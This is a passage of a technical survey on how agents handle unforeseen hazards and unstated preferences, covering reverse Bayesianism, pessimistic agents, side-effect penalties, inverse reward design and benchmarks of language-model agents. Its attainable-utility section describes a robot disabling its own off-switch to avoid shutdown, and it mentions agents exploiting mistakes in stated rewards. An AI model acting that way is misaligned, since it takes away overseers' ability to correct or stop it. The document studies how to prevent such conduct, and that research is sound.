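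A long search can find nothing even when a lot is left to find. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which having more undiscovered actions makes each discovery harder, with $D(j,t) = 1/(t+j)$. The chance of finding nothing in $t$ attempts is then $j/(t+j)$. If 9,000 actions remain, an agent has a 90% chance of finding none of them in 1,000 attempts. Without an upper limit on the number of actions, the agent can't tell when to stop. Halpern and colleagues normally assume instead that more undiscovered actions make a discovery at least as likely, which is reasonable for actions. This assumption may be less reasonable for hazards, since a ward with many hidden dangers may also be one that nobody has documented.

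### Making room for a new consequence

If the search succeeds and a nurse tells the robot about the oxygen line, the robot has to fit a new consequence into its beliefs. Karni and Vierø define a state as a complete list of what each available act would lead to. Two routes and two possible consequences, "on time" and "late", give four states, and adding "cuts off oxygen" as a third consequence gives nine.

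Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks options that differ only in the old states. They also assume that its attitude to known risks stays the same. For an agent that maximises expected utility, it follows that any two old states $s$ and $s'$ must keep the same relative probability:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(s')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s')}.$$

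When a discovery adds states to the learner's model, reverse Bayesianism scales down the probabilities of the old states in proportion. This is the reverse of Bayes' rule, which scales up the probabilities of the remaining states when evidence rules some out.

Suppose the robot expected to arrive on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2 if it took the carpet route. Arriving on time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 5, so the route's expected value was 9. The corridor is worth 6 and has no oxygen line under it. Cutting off a patient's oxygen is worth −100.

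| Probability of cutting off oxygen | On time | Late | Value of the carpet route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 7.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | −1.9 |

Both lower rows satisfy the rule, since "on time" is still four times as likely as "late". But the robot should take the carpet in one case and the corridor in the other. It should switch when the probability of cutting off oxygen exceeds about 2.8%, and the rule doesn't determine that probability.

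Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't supply the probabilities of new events, and reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply its starting probabilities either. An economist can work out both from a person's choices. That is a fair answer if the aim is to describe someone who already makes choices, but the robot needs the probabilities in order to choose. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* adds an assumption, act independence, under which the probabilities of the new events determine all the others, but someone still has to provide the new events' probabilities.

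### When a discovery changes old beliefs

The main objection to reverse Bayesianism is that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a man's partner says she is working late, but he then sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. An affair should now seem less likely relative to a warm friendship, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of their probabilities fixed.

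The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose it has seen a nurse steer round the carpet, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to habit and 0.2 to her avoiding a hazard, either a wet floor or a loose board. Once it learns about oxygen lines, the odds of habit against hazard should fall, because she could also be avoiding a line. They do fall if the robot applies the rule to the wet floor and the loose board separately and adds the oxygen line as a third hazard. If the line gets a probability of 0.2, habit falls to 0.64 and the three hazards together rise to 0.36. But if the robot applies the rule to "habit" and "hazard" directly, the odds stay at four to one.

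Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible when the new possibilities exclude all the old ones, as new consequences do in Karni and Vierø's model. But they argue that it can fail even when a discovery only divides old possibilities more finely. In their example, someone wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. Suppose the two genres at first seemed equally likely. If there is an 80% chance that the cinema's owner picked an easy film, and 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, the chance of a thriller rises to 62%.

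Defenders can say that the viewer should have thought of this before, or that the viewer first makes the discovery and then learns in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find the second reply artificial, because nothing happens between the two stages that could count as new evidence. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two different stages. He responds to counterexamples by Mahtani by arguing that we must explain how an agent's set of possibilities changes before we can say how its probabilities should extend to the new set.

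It seems safest for a planner to keep the old ratios only where it has checked that the discovery is irrelevant to them. It should also reconsider old evidence. The three alarms made a loose floorboard look likely, but a squeezed oxygen line would explain them better. A robot that assigns a small probability to the line being squeezed without reconsidering the alarms would ignore its best evidence of the danger.

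### Reserving probability for something else

The robot could instead include a "something else" row in its table from the start. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. When the robot learns about the oxygen line, it can move some of the catch-all's probability to a new row, so that row doesn't start at zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", makes sense from the agent's point of view. They argue that to understand it, the agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those it can't describe. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this case against catch-alls fails, and that orthodox Bayesianism can treat growing awareness as an increase in the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart. On that view, the robot always allowed for the oxygen line but couldn't distinguish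 it from other things it hadn't thought of.

Even if de Canson is right, a planner has a practical problem, because a catch-all makes no predictions. Suppose the robot gives "something else" a probability of 0.05 and reduces "coincidence" to 0.94 to make room. To update after an alarm, it needs the probability of an alarm if the cause is something missing from its model, which it can't calculate from that model.

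| Assumed chance of an alarm under "something else" | Probability of "something else" after three alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 |

The answer depends almost entirely on a number the designer has made up.

Experience can suggest how much probability to reserve for unforeseen hazards. Steele and Stefánsson cite a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin that bases this probability on how often the agent has been surprised before. If a hospital has introduced robots on 40 wards and met an unforeseen hazard on four of them, 10% is a sensible figure for the next ward. That could justify a month of supervised running or setting aside some money for repairs.

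A catch-all for unforeseen hazards doesn't help the robot choose a route if it assumes the same risk on every route. Suppose an unforeseen hazard would reduce a route's value by 100 and has a 10% chance of occurring on either of two routes. Both routes lose 10 in expected value, and the better one is still better. The catch-all changes the choice only if the designer assumes that surprises are more likely on some routes than on others. For example, a 5% chance on an unfamiliar route worth 10 reduces its expected value to 5, while a 0.1% chance on a familiar route worth 6 reduces its expected value to 5.9. The robot should then take the familiar route.

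### A worst case over plausible worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give an agent a huge range of specific hypotheses instead of one vague one. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, which may be infinite, and gives each a positive probability. A world-model predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far, so the agent never has to be in the same state twice. It also has a set of models of how its mentor behaves. At each step it does the following:

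1. Update the probabilities of the world-models and mentor-models by Bayes' rule.
2. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$.
3. Find the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these worlds.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate what the mentor would earn in that world. Hand over to the mentor if this beats the worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise follow the policy.

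Suppose the robot has three world-models, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Probability | Value of the carpet | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ward | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Slow carpet | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Crossing the carpet ends all reward | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

With $\beta = 0.8$, the robot considers only the ordinary-ward model and takes the carpet. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers the slow-carpet model and takes the corridor. With $\beta = 0.99$, it considers all three models, and the carpet's worst-case value falls to zero. If it also had a plausible model in which taking the corridor ended all reward, neither route would have a positive worst-case value, and it would call the nurse. If she took the corridor and rewards kept coming, the robot would rule out that model.

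The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's earlier theorem about agents that explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated doesn't apply, because this agent doesn't try to approach the best attainable performance in every possible world.

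### The guarantee about unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot driving over a particular patch. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy of it in which all reward stops for good once $E$ happens. Write $w(\mu)$ for the initial probability of the true world, and $c_E$ for the initial probability of the copy divided by $w(\mu)$. Then

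$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The proof relies on the true world and its copy making identical predictions until $E$ happens. No evidence before then can separate them, so until then the copy remains $c_E$ times as probable as the truth. The true world's probability is also unlikely to fall far, since the chance that it ever drops to a tenth of its initial value is at most 10%. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy therefore stays among the plausible worlds, which gives any policy that immediately causes $E$ a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

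The agent can need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true world starts with a probability of one in a million, and the copy is a thousandth as probable. To keep the chance of failure to 1%, $1-\beta$ can be at most $10^{-11}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent can learn which world it is in. If this raises the probability of the true world to one half, $1-\beta$ can be as high as $5 \times 10^{-6}$. More data can't remove the factor $c_E$, because the copy fits the data just as well.

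No fixed value of $\beta$ protects against every unprecedented event. The robot's 1,000th delivery is also unprecedented, and a robot that avoided all novelty would never make that delivery. In practice, $\beta$ determines which events are probable enough for the robot to take into account.

### Does pessimism cover unknown unknowns?

This approach covers hazards that the designers don't know about. The agent only needs one of its hypotheses to be "reward ends if I cross here". Nobody has to tell it that crossing the patch is bad, or even mention the patch. It doesn't need to know why reward would end, so it doesn't need the concept of an oxygen line. This improves on a catch-all because each hypothesis is tied to something the agent might do.

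But while Cohen and Hutter's agent can be uncertain about a vast number of things, it can't be unaware of the hazard in the sense of the missing row in the first table. The theorem requires the agent's hypotheses to include both $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ from the start. If the true world is missing, $w(\mu)$ is zero and the bound is meaningless. The remaining models may all predict that crossing the patch is harmless, in which case the worst of them will too. The title's claim therefore holds for the designers' unknown unknowns, but not for the agent's.

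Cohen and Hutter make the assumption easier to accept by choosing a very large class. For the safety theorem, it contains every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. If the true world is in that class and a program can recognise $E$ quickly enough, the class also contains the copy. However, the agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models. They hope that practical approximations will keep its good properties. But a robot on a real ward would have a much smaller class, which could again lack the hypothesis it needs.

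Even the ideal agent can recognise an event only from its own history of actions, observations and rewards. It can recognise that it is crossing the third square, but not that it is squeezing the oxygen line if someone can move the line without the robot observing any difference. Also, if the nurse drove the robot over the third square before anyone laid the line, crossing that square is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem offers no protection when the robot does it again.

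The theorem also guarantees only that the robot's calls to the nurse eventually become rare, without giving a rate. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. With $1-\beta$ at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the robot would have to take seriously a great many worlds in which some harmless novelty ends all reward, and the nurse would have to demonstrate each novelty. A practical robot needs a shorter list of novelties to worry about, such as changes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require.

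## What should a learner leave alone when nobody has said so?

Unlike the oxygen line, the rug in the household robot's living room is on its map, and the robot can tell when its wheels touch it. But if nobody has mentioned the rug, the robot has no reason to treat it differently from the rest of the floor, so it takes the quicker route and leaves tracks. It could treat everything as locked until someone gives permission, as Zhang's robot does, but it would then need an answer about every object in its way. Other methods require less input from people. The robot can start work and learn from complaints, apply a general penalty for changing things, or look for evidence of what people would have told it.

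### Giving up part of the reward

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, study agents that learn about side effects after they start work. They consider only effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, such as a dirty rug, so the robot can afford to cause a few. Its task comes first, but the user allows it a slack $\delta$, the most expected reward it may give up to avoid harm. If $V^*$ is the best reward the robot could earn by ignoring side effects, it may choose any policy $\pi$ with

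$$V^* - V(\pi) \le \delta,$$

and it looks for the one with the lowest expected penalty for side effects. The user doesn't have to decide how many seconds a clean rug is worth, only how much slower the robot may be.

An algorithm in the same paper finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. It solves the planning problem, removes every action that causes a side effect, solves it again and takes the difference between the two results. For the household robot, this is $9 - 8.1 = 0.9$. If no route remains, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack.

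The smallest slack that avoids all harm can still sacrifice too much of the task's value. In one of Saisubramanian and colleagues' examples, giving up half the value avoids all harm, while giving up a quarter leaves an expected penalty of 3. The algorithm sets the slack at half, even if the user would happily accept a penalty of 3.

Before the robot can plan this way, it has to learn which actions do harm. It collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for actions nobody has commented on, and plans again. Several kinds of feedback can work, but each has a weakness.

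| Feedback | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can seldom give an exact figure |
| Approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions | A simple yes or no doesn't show how bad an action is |
| Corrections while the robot works | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations of the task | They contain nothing about places the demonstrator didn't go |
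| The robot's own exploration in a simulator | The designer has to build the penalties into the simulator |

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these kinds of feedback in simulations of pushing a box across a room with rugs and driving through puddles near pedestrians. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 answers, but demonstrations didn't always help, even when there were more of them. Avoiding all side effects typically required a slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost.

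The robot learned less well when the researchers removed floor type from the features available to it. It then received complaints about some pushes but not others, and had no way to connect them to the rug.

### Spending the slack in one place

The method can also leave slack unused, because it limits how much the robot may lose in each state. The robot may choose only actions that lose at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a slack of $\delta = 0.9$, the household robot may lose 0.09 per decision. Turning into the corridor loses the whole 0.9 at once, so the robot still crosses the rug, even though the algorithm calculated that a slack of 0.9 is enough.

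In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) point out this flaw and limit the reward lost over the whole task instead of at each decision. The robot can therefore use all its slack on one decision. Their planner solves a constrained MDP in which one constraint sets this limit and others limit the expected number of side effects of each kind.

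In their box-pushing test, the robot could wrap the box in a protective sheet before crossing the rug. The earlier method caused a side effect in about 97% of runs, even with perfect knowledge of which actions did harm. The new method found no acceptable policy when the slack was 15%, but it caused no side effects when the slack was 20%. In the driving test, side effects fell from every run to about one run in 2,000.

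Like Low and Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues cover harms that depend on a whole run, such as a splash at every puddle. They train a small controller that moves between a few internal states during the run and predicts at the end how serious the harm was. For box-pushing, a controller with eight internal states, trained on 75 runs, correctly classified about 91% of 305 new ones. The planner then treats the controller's internal state as part of the robot's state.

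### Changing the room

A person can change the robot's surroundings instead of the robot. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' second method, the robot shows the person a few sample runs. The person estimates the damage and picks the change to the room that reduces penalties the most, after subtracting a penalty for making the change. The robot then plans again. If it can no longer do its task within the slack, the person undoes the change and tries another.

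Suppose the robot's route crosses a rug of ten squares, for a penalty of 5. In the paper's experiments, a protective sheet costs 2 and removing the rug costs 4, so the sheet is better, with a net benefit of 3 instead of 1. The robot doesn't need to know that rugs exist, and the method works even if rugs cover the whole floor.

In the box-pushing test, the person could choose from 24 changes. After at most five sample runs, the algorithm found one that prevented all side effects without altering the robot's route. In a driving test with potholes, it prevented all side effects after ten sample runs when it could consider every change, but not when it could consider only four. The method is useful only where someone controls the surroundings, and a permanent change may interfere with other tasks or other robots.

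### A penalty for change in general

With both methods, someone has to recognise that tracks on the rug are a problem. A designer who can't foresee what people will mind can instead charge the robot for changing things in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

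Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for that difference. A ban on irreversible change would be too rigid, because a robot couldn't break eggs to make an omelette.

One possible measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once the robot has broken one vase, it can never get back, so it pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over all states:

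$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

$R(s;x)$ measures how easily the robot can get from state $s$ to state $x$. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability of ever getting there.

Suppose a vase stands on the quickest route to the kitchen, and walking round it takes one more move. The direct route is worth 9 and the longer one 8.1. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach every state, including those where the vase is broken. Once the vase is broken, the robot can never reach the half of the states in which it is whole, so breaking it has a penalty of $0.5\beta$ and walking round it has none. If the penalty applies only once, on the robot's first move, the robot will walk round whenever $\beta$ is above 1.8. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 1, so the robot would still break an egg for an omelette worth more than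 1.

The relative reachability penalty grows with each vase a robot breaks, but by less each time. Breaking two vases makes three quarters of the states unreachable, and breaking ten leaves only one in 1,024 reachable. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds only about 0.001, so the robot has less and less reason to be careful as it breaks more.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers correct a reward when they see it go wrong. A correction comes too late if the vase is already in pieces. The robot should therefore protect its ability to pursue whatever reward it eventually gets. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives it some auxiliary rewards $R_i$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most it could earn from $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The robot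 then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

For the vase, suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every move that ends with the vase whole, and another gives 1 for every move that ends with it broken. The robot is next to the vase and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it does nothing now, it can still earn 10 from the first reward, or 9 from the second by breaking the vase on its next move. If it breaks the vase now, the figures are 0 and 10. The penalty is $\lambda(10+1)/19$, or about $0.58\lambda$.

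| Move | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Attainable utility, $\gamma = 0.996$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Step aside but stay within reach of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step out of reach | 0 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The second reward is for breaking the vase, so the robot gets a small penalty for stepping out of reach, which would delay the break. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a low $\gamma$ discouraged movement for this kind of reason, and about 0.996 worked best in the test where they searched for the optimal value.

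Neither auxiliary reward has to match what the household wants. Turner and colleagues made auxiliary rewards by giving each state a random value between 0 and 1. In a grid world where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, five of these rewards were enough to stop it from doing so. They conclude that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. That is convincing for a small grid, where every state is meaningful. It is less clear what a random reward would protect when a robot sees camera images, since most differences between images don't matter to anyone.

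Setting the weight $\lambda$ too high can also stop the robot from working. In those tests, reaching the goal earned the agent 1 and ended the run, so it could no longer earn any auxiliary reward. This made the penalty for finishing exactly $\lambda$, and the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the robot does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ during operation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

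### Which world should the robot compare with?

The robot's behaviour also depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world changes even when the robot does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot has a reason to take the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

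The robot could instead compare the world with a baseline, which is how the world would be if the robot had never acted. The customer then eats in both versions, and the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break unless the robot rescues it, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for doing so. If the robot loses 0.1 for each step on which the world differs from the baseline, where the vase breaks, it loses 2 by keeping the vase safe for 20 steps. It scores higher by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

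Both papers recommend a stepwise baseline, which is how the world would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the robot is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it.

However, comparing the world right after each action misses delayed effects. A vase is still whole just after the robot puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. The remedy is to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on, both with and without the action, and compare the two predictions. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, multiplying the weight by $\gamma$ each time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a vase that breaks two steps later counts 0.81 times as much as one that breaks at once.

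Looking ahead also matters when the robot can disable its own off-switch. In Turner and colleagues' example, the robot will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step it stays on. With $\gamma = 0.996$, it can get 250 by disabling the switch now, or 249 by waiting one step and then disabling it. The penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The penalty is much larger if we compare what happens when the robot does nothing after each choice, because it stays on if it has disabled the switch and shuts down if it has waited. The version of their agent without this comparison failed the test.

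The same example explains why Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses. Disabling the switch increases what the robot can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would leave it free to avoid correction.

The stepwise baseline removes some good incentives along with the bad. Suppose the robot opens a fridge to fetch milk. It is penalized for the food that would spoil if it then did nothing. Closing the door would save the food, but attainable utility preservation penalizes that too, because it is another change from doing nothing. Relative reachability doesn't penalize closing the door, but it doesn't cancel the earlier penalty either, so the robot has no reason to use a move on it. The older inaction baseline would have given the robot a reason to close the door.

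Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on small grid worlds. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided interference and offsetting when they used the stepwise baseline, and both penalised larger damage more. The researchers call avoiding these failures a bare minimum and don't claim to have solved the problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that such penalties may discourage welcome side effects too, because they don't account for what people want.

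### The stated reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has a robot treat its stated reward as evidence about the designer's true aims, not as a complete description of them. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by their true aims. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards would explain the stated one.

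Suppose the household robot's designer chose a reward that ignores rugs over one that penalises crossing them. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the designer minds it crossing rugs, in which case crossing one loses 5. Assume the designer chooses each reward with probability proportional to $e^V$, where $V$ is the true value of the behaviour that reward leads to.

| Where the designer tested the robot | Chance of ignoring rugs if the designer doesn't mind | Chance of ignoring rugs if the designer minds | Probability that the designer minds |
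|---|---|---|---|
| A home with no rug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A home with a rug on the quicker route | 0.71 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

In a home with a rug, a designer who minded the robot crossing it would have seen this happen and changed the reward. If the reward still doesn't penalise crossing rugs, that is strong evidence that the designer doesn't mind. In a home with no rug, the robot behaves the same with or without the penalty, so leaving it out provides no evidence about what the designer wants.

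If a robot has information that it was never tested near rugs, it can treat them cautiously, for example by assuming the worst plausible reward for crossing one and taking the corridor instead. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as risk-averse behaviour in new situations. It reports that agents in the original experiments exploited mistakes in the stated reward less often, and that the system can ask the user about the states it is most unsure of.

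*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a way to find the gaps before the robot starts work. An assistant proposes new test environments, which for the household robot might include a home with a rug. For each one, the designer writes a reward that works there, and the assistant treats that reward as evidence only about the environment it was written for.

All this assumes the designer pays attention. If the designer tested the robot in a home with a rug but looked only at delivery times, the robot would assign a 2% probability to something that may well be true. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that the 2017 algorithm doesn't scale to large, complex settings, as its creators acknowledge. They warn that changing the reward of a robot already in use requires extensive testing, in case the change creates new risks.

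### The room as a clue

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) treats what people have left intact as evidence of their preferences. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it. The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, models how people with different preferences would have acted before the robot arrived and how likely those actions were to leave the room as it is now.

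Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 5% chance of knocking it over on each crossing, and someone who does care has a 0.01% chance. The robot begins with a 10% probability that the household cares. If people have crossed the room 100 times and the vase is still whole, that probability rises to about 95%. If the household moved in this morning and has crossed the room once, it rises only to about 10.5%.

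A robot can't always tell from the state of a room what people want left alone. If walking on a carpet leaves no mark, the carpet looks the same whether or not people avoid it. A new oxygen line hasn't been there long enough for its condition to reveal anything. The state of the room may also mislead the robot. If a lamp has been broken for a year, the robot might infer that the owner doesn't care about it, when the owner may keep meaning to mend it.

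This idea also helps explain why doing nothing is an attractive baseline. People have already arranged the room to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to spoil it than improve it. But the room's arrangement can also point to things the robot should do, which a penalty for change can't.

Working out every possible past is practical only in small worlds. The method in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) instead learns a model that runs backwards in time from the present state, along with its own description of the relevant features. On simulated robots, it learned to perform a task fairly well from a few states that a skilled policy had produced. According to the paper, evidence from the state of the world can't completely replace direct information about reward.

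### What language models leave alone

A language model may not need a complaint or a broken vase to predict that people want their vases whole, because the text it was trained on is full of such information. But an agent built on the model may not use that information unless someone asks it to.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests 16 models on 205 requests that leave something important unsaid. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup. For each test, a language model simulates a small world of apps and settings, based on actions available on an iPhone. The agent can discover the unstated requirements by looking around in this world. Another model checks the agent's actions against a list of conditions, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. The table gives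 the percentage of tests passed by some of the stronger models.

| Model | All tests | Risk of irreversible harm | Privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 35.7 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek V3p1 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 21.7 |

Only 56 tests concerned irreversible harm, so Claude Opus 4.5's lead in that column is only one test. Partial success was common, with GPT-5.2-pro meeting 72.7% of the conditions in an average test.

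Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Often it had acted without looking, for example by changing a setting without first checking the calendar. In other cases it had switched on a feature but missed related settings, or hadn't checked whether a change should be temporary. Giving the models more time to reason helped only two of them, by about 1.5 percentage points.

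These scores don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a test only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. That removed the tests that every leading model found easy. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, although a question would sometimes have been the best response. The unstated requirements reflect the researchers' view of what users expect, and those expectations may differ between cultures and age groups. The scores apply only to models available in early 2026. Later models may do better, but newer models don't always improve, since GPT-5 scored higher than both GPT-5.1 (20.5%) and GPT-5.2 (33.7%).

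Testing a model with and without stated rules shows whether it fails because it doesn't know a rule or because it can't follow it. In *SPOC*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated one-armed household robot. The robot had to finish chores while following rules such as turning off a tap in time or washing a bowl before putting food in it. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded safely in 28% of attempts when its instructions included the rules and in 1.33% when they didn't. Without the rules, none of the other nine models succeeded with the same prompting method, and GPT-5 mini succeeded in at most 2.67% of attempts with two other methods.

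The difference is large, but the test has only 25 tasks, and 1.33% is one success in 75 attempts. Some of the rules also set a deadline, such as closing a tap within three steps. Common sense might be enough to work out that the tap should be closed, but not that the fourth step is too late. Most of the models were small, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Even when the rules were stated, the best model failed nearly three quarters of the time, so much of the difficulty was in doing the chores themselves.

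An agent may be able to work out unstated rules by trial. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a model that acts with one that reviews the record every six steps, suggests which hidden rules might explain the failures and proposes a new plan. On a set of household tasks in a text-based world, this raised a small Llama model's score from 32 to 63 out of 100. On tasks from types of environment that the reviewing model hadn't been trained on, the gain averaged nearly 10 points.

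But the hidden rules in these tests describe how the world works. For example, the agent can't hold two objects at once. If it tries, it is told that nothing happened and can try again, losing only time. If it breaks an unstated rule about a vase, the vase breaks, and the agent may still complete its task and see no sign of failure.

A model may act more safely if it thinks about the rules first. In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model first reads the task as a safety expert would and lists three to five specific constraints, such as not deleting protected files. It then generates several possible actions, combines and revises them, and picks one that is safe and useful, or stops if none is safe. In simulated tasks with software tools, this reduced GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0%, with a slight drop in helpfulness. For GPT-3.5, listing the constraints alone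 reduced the rate from 31.7% to 7.1%.

So these models could name relevant constraints that they hadn't applied unprompted. The tests used older models. Another language model judged whether the behaviour was unsafe, so the tests would have missed any hazard that neither model recognised. A written list still has one practical advantage over a penalty inside a reward function, because the user can read it before the agent starts and add the vase if it is missing.
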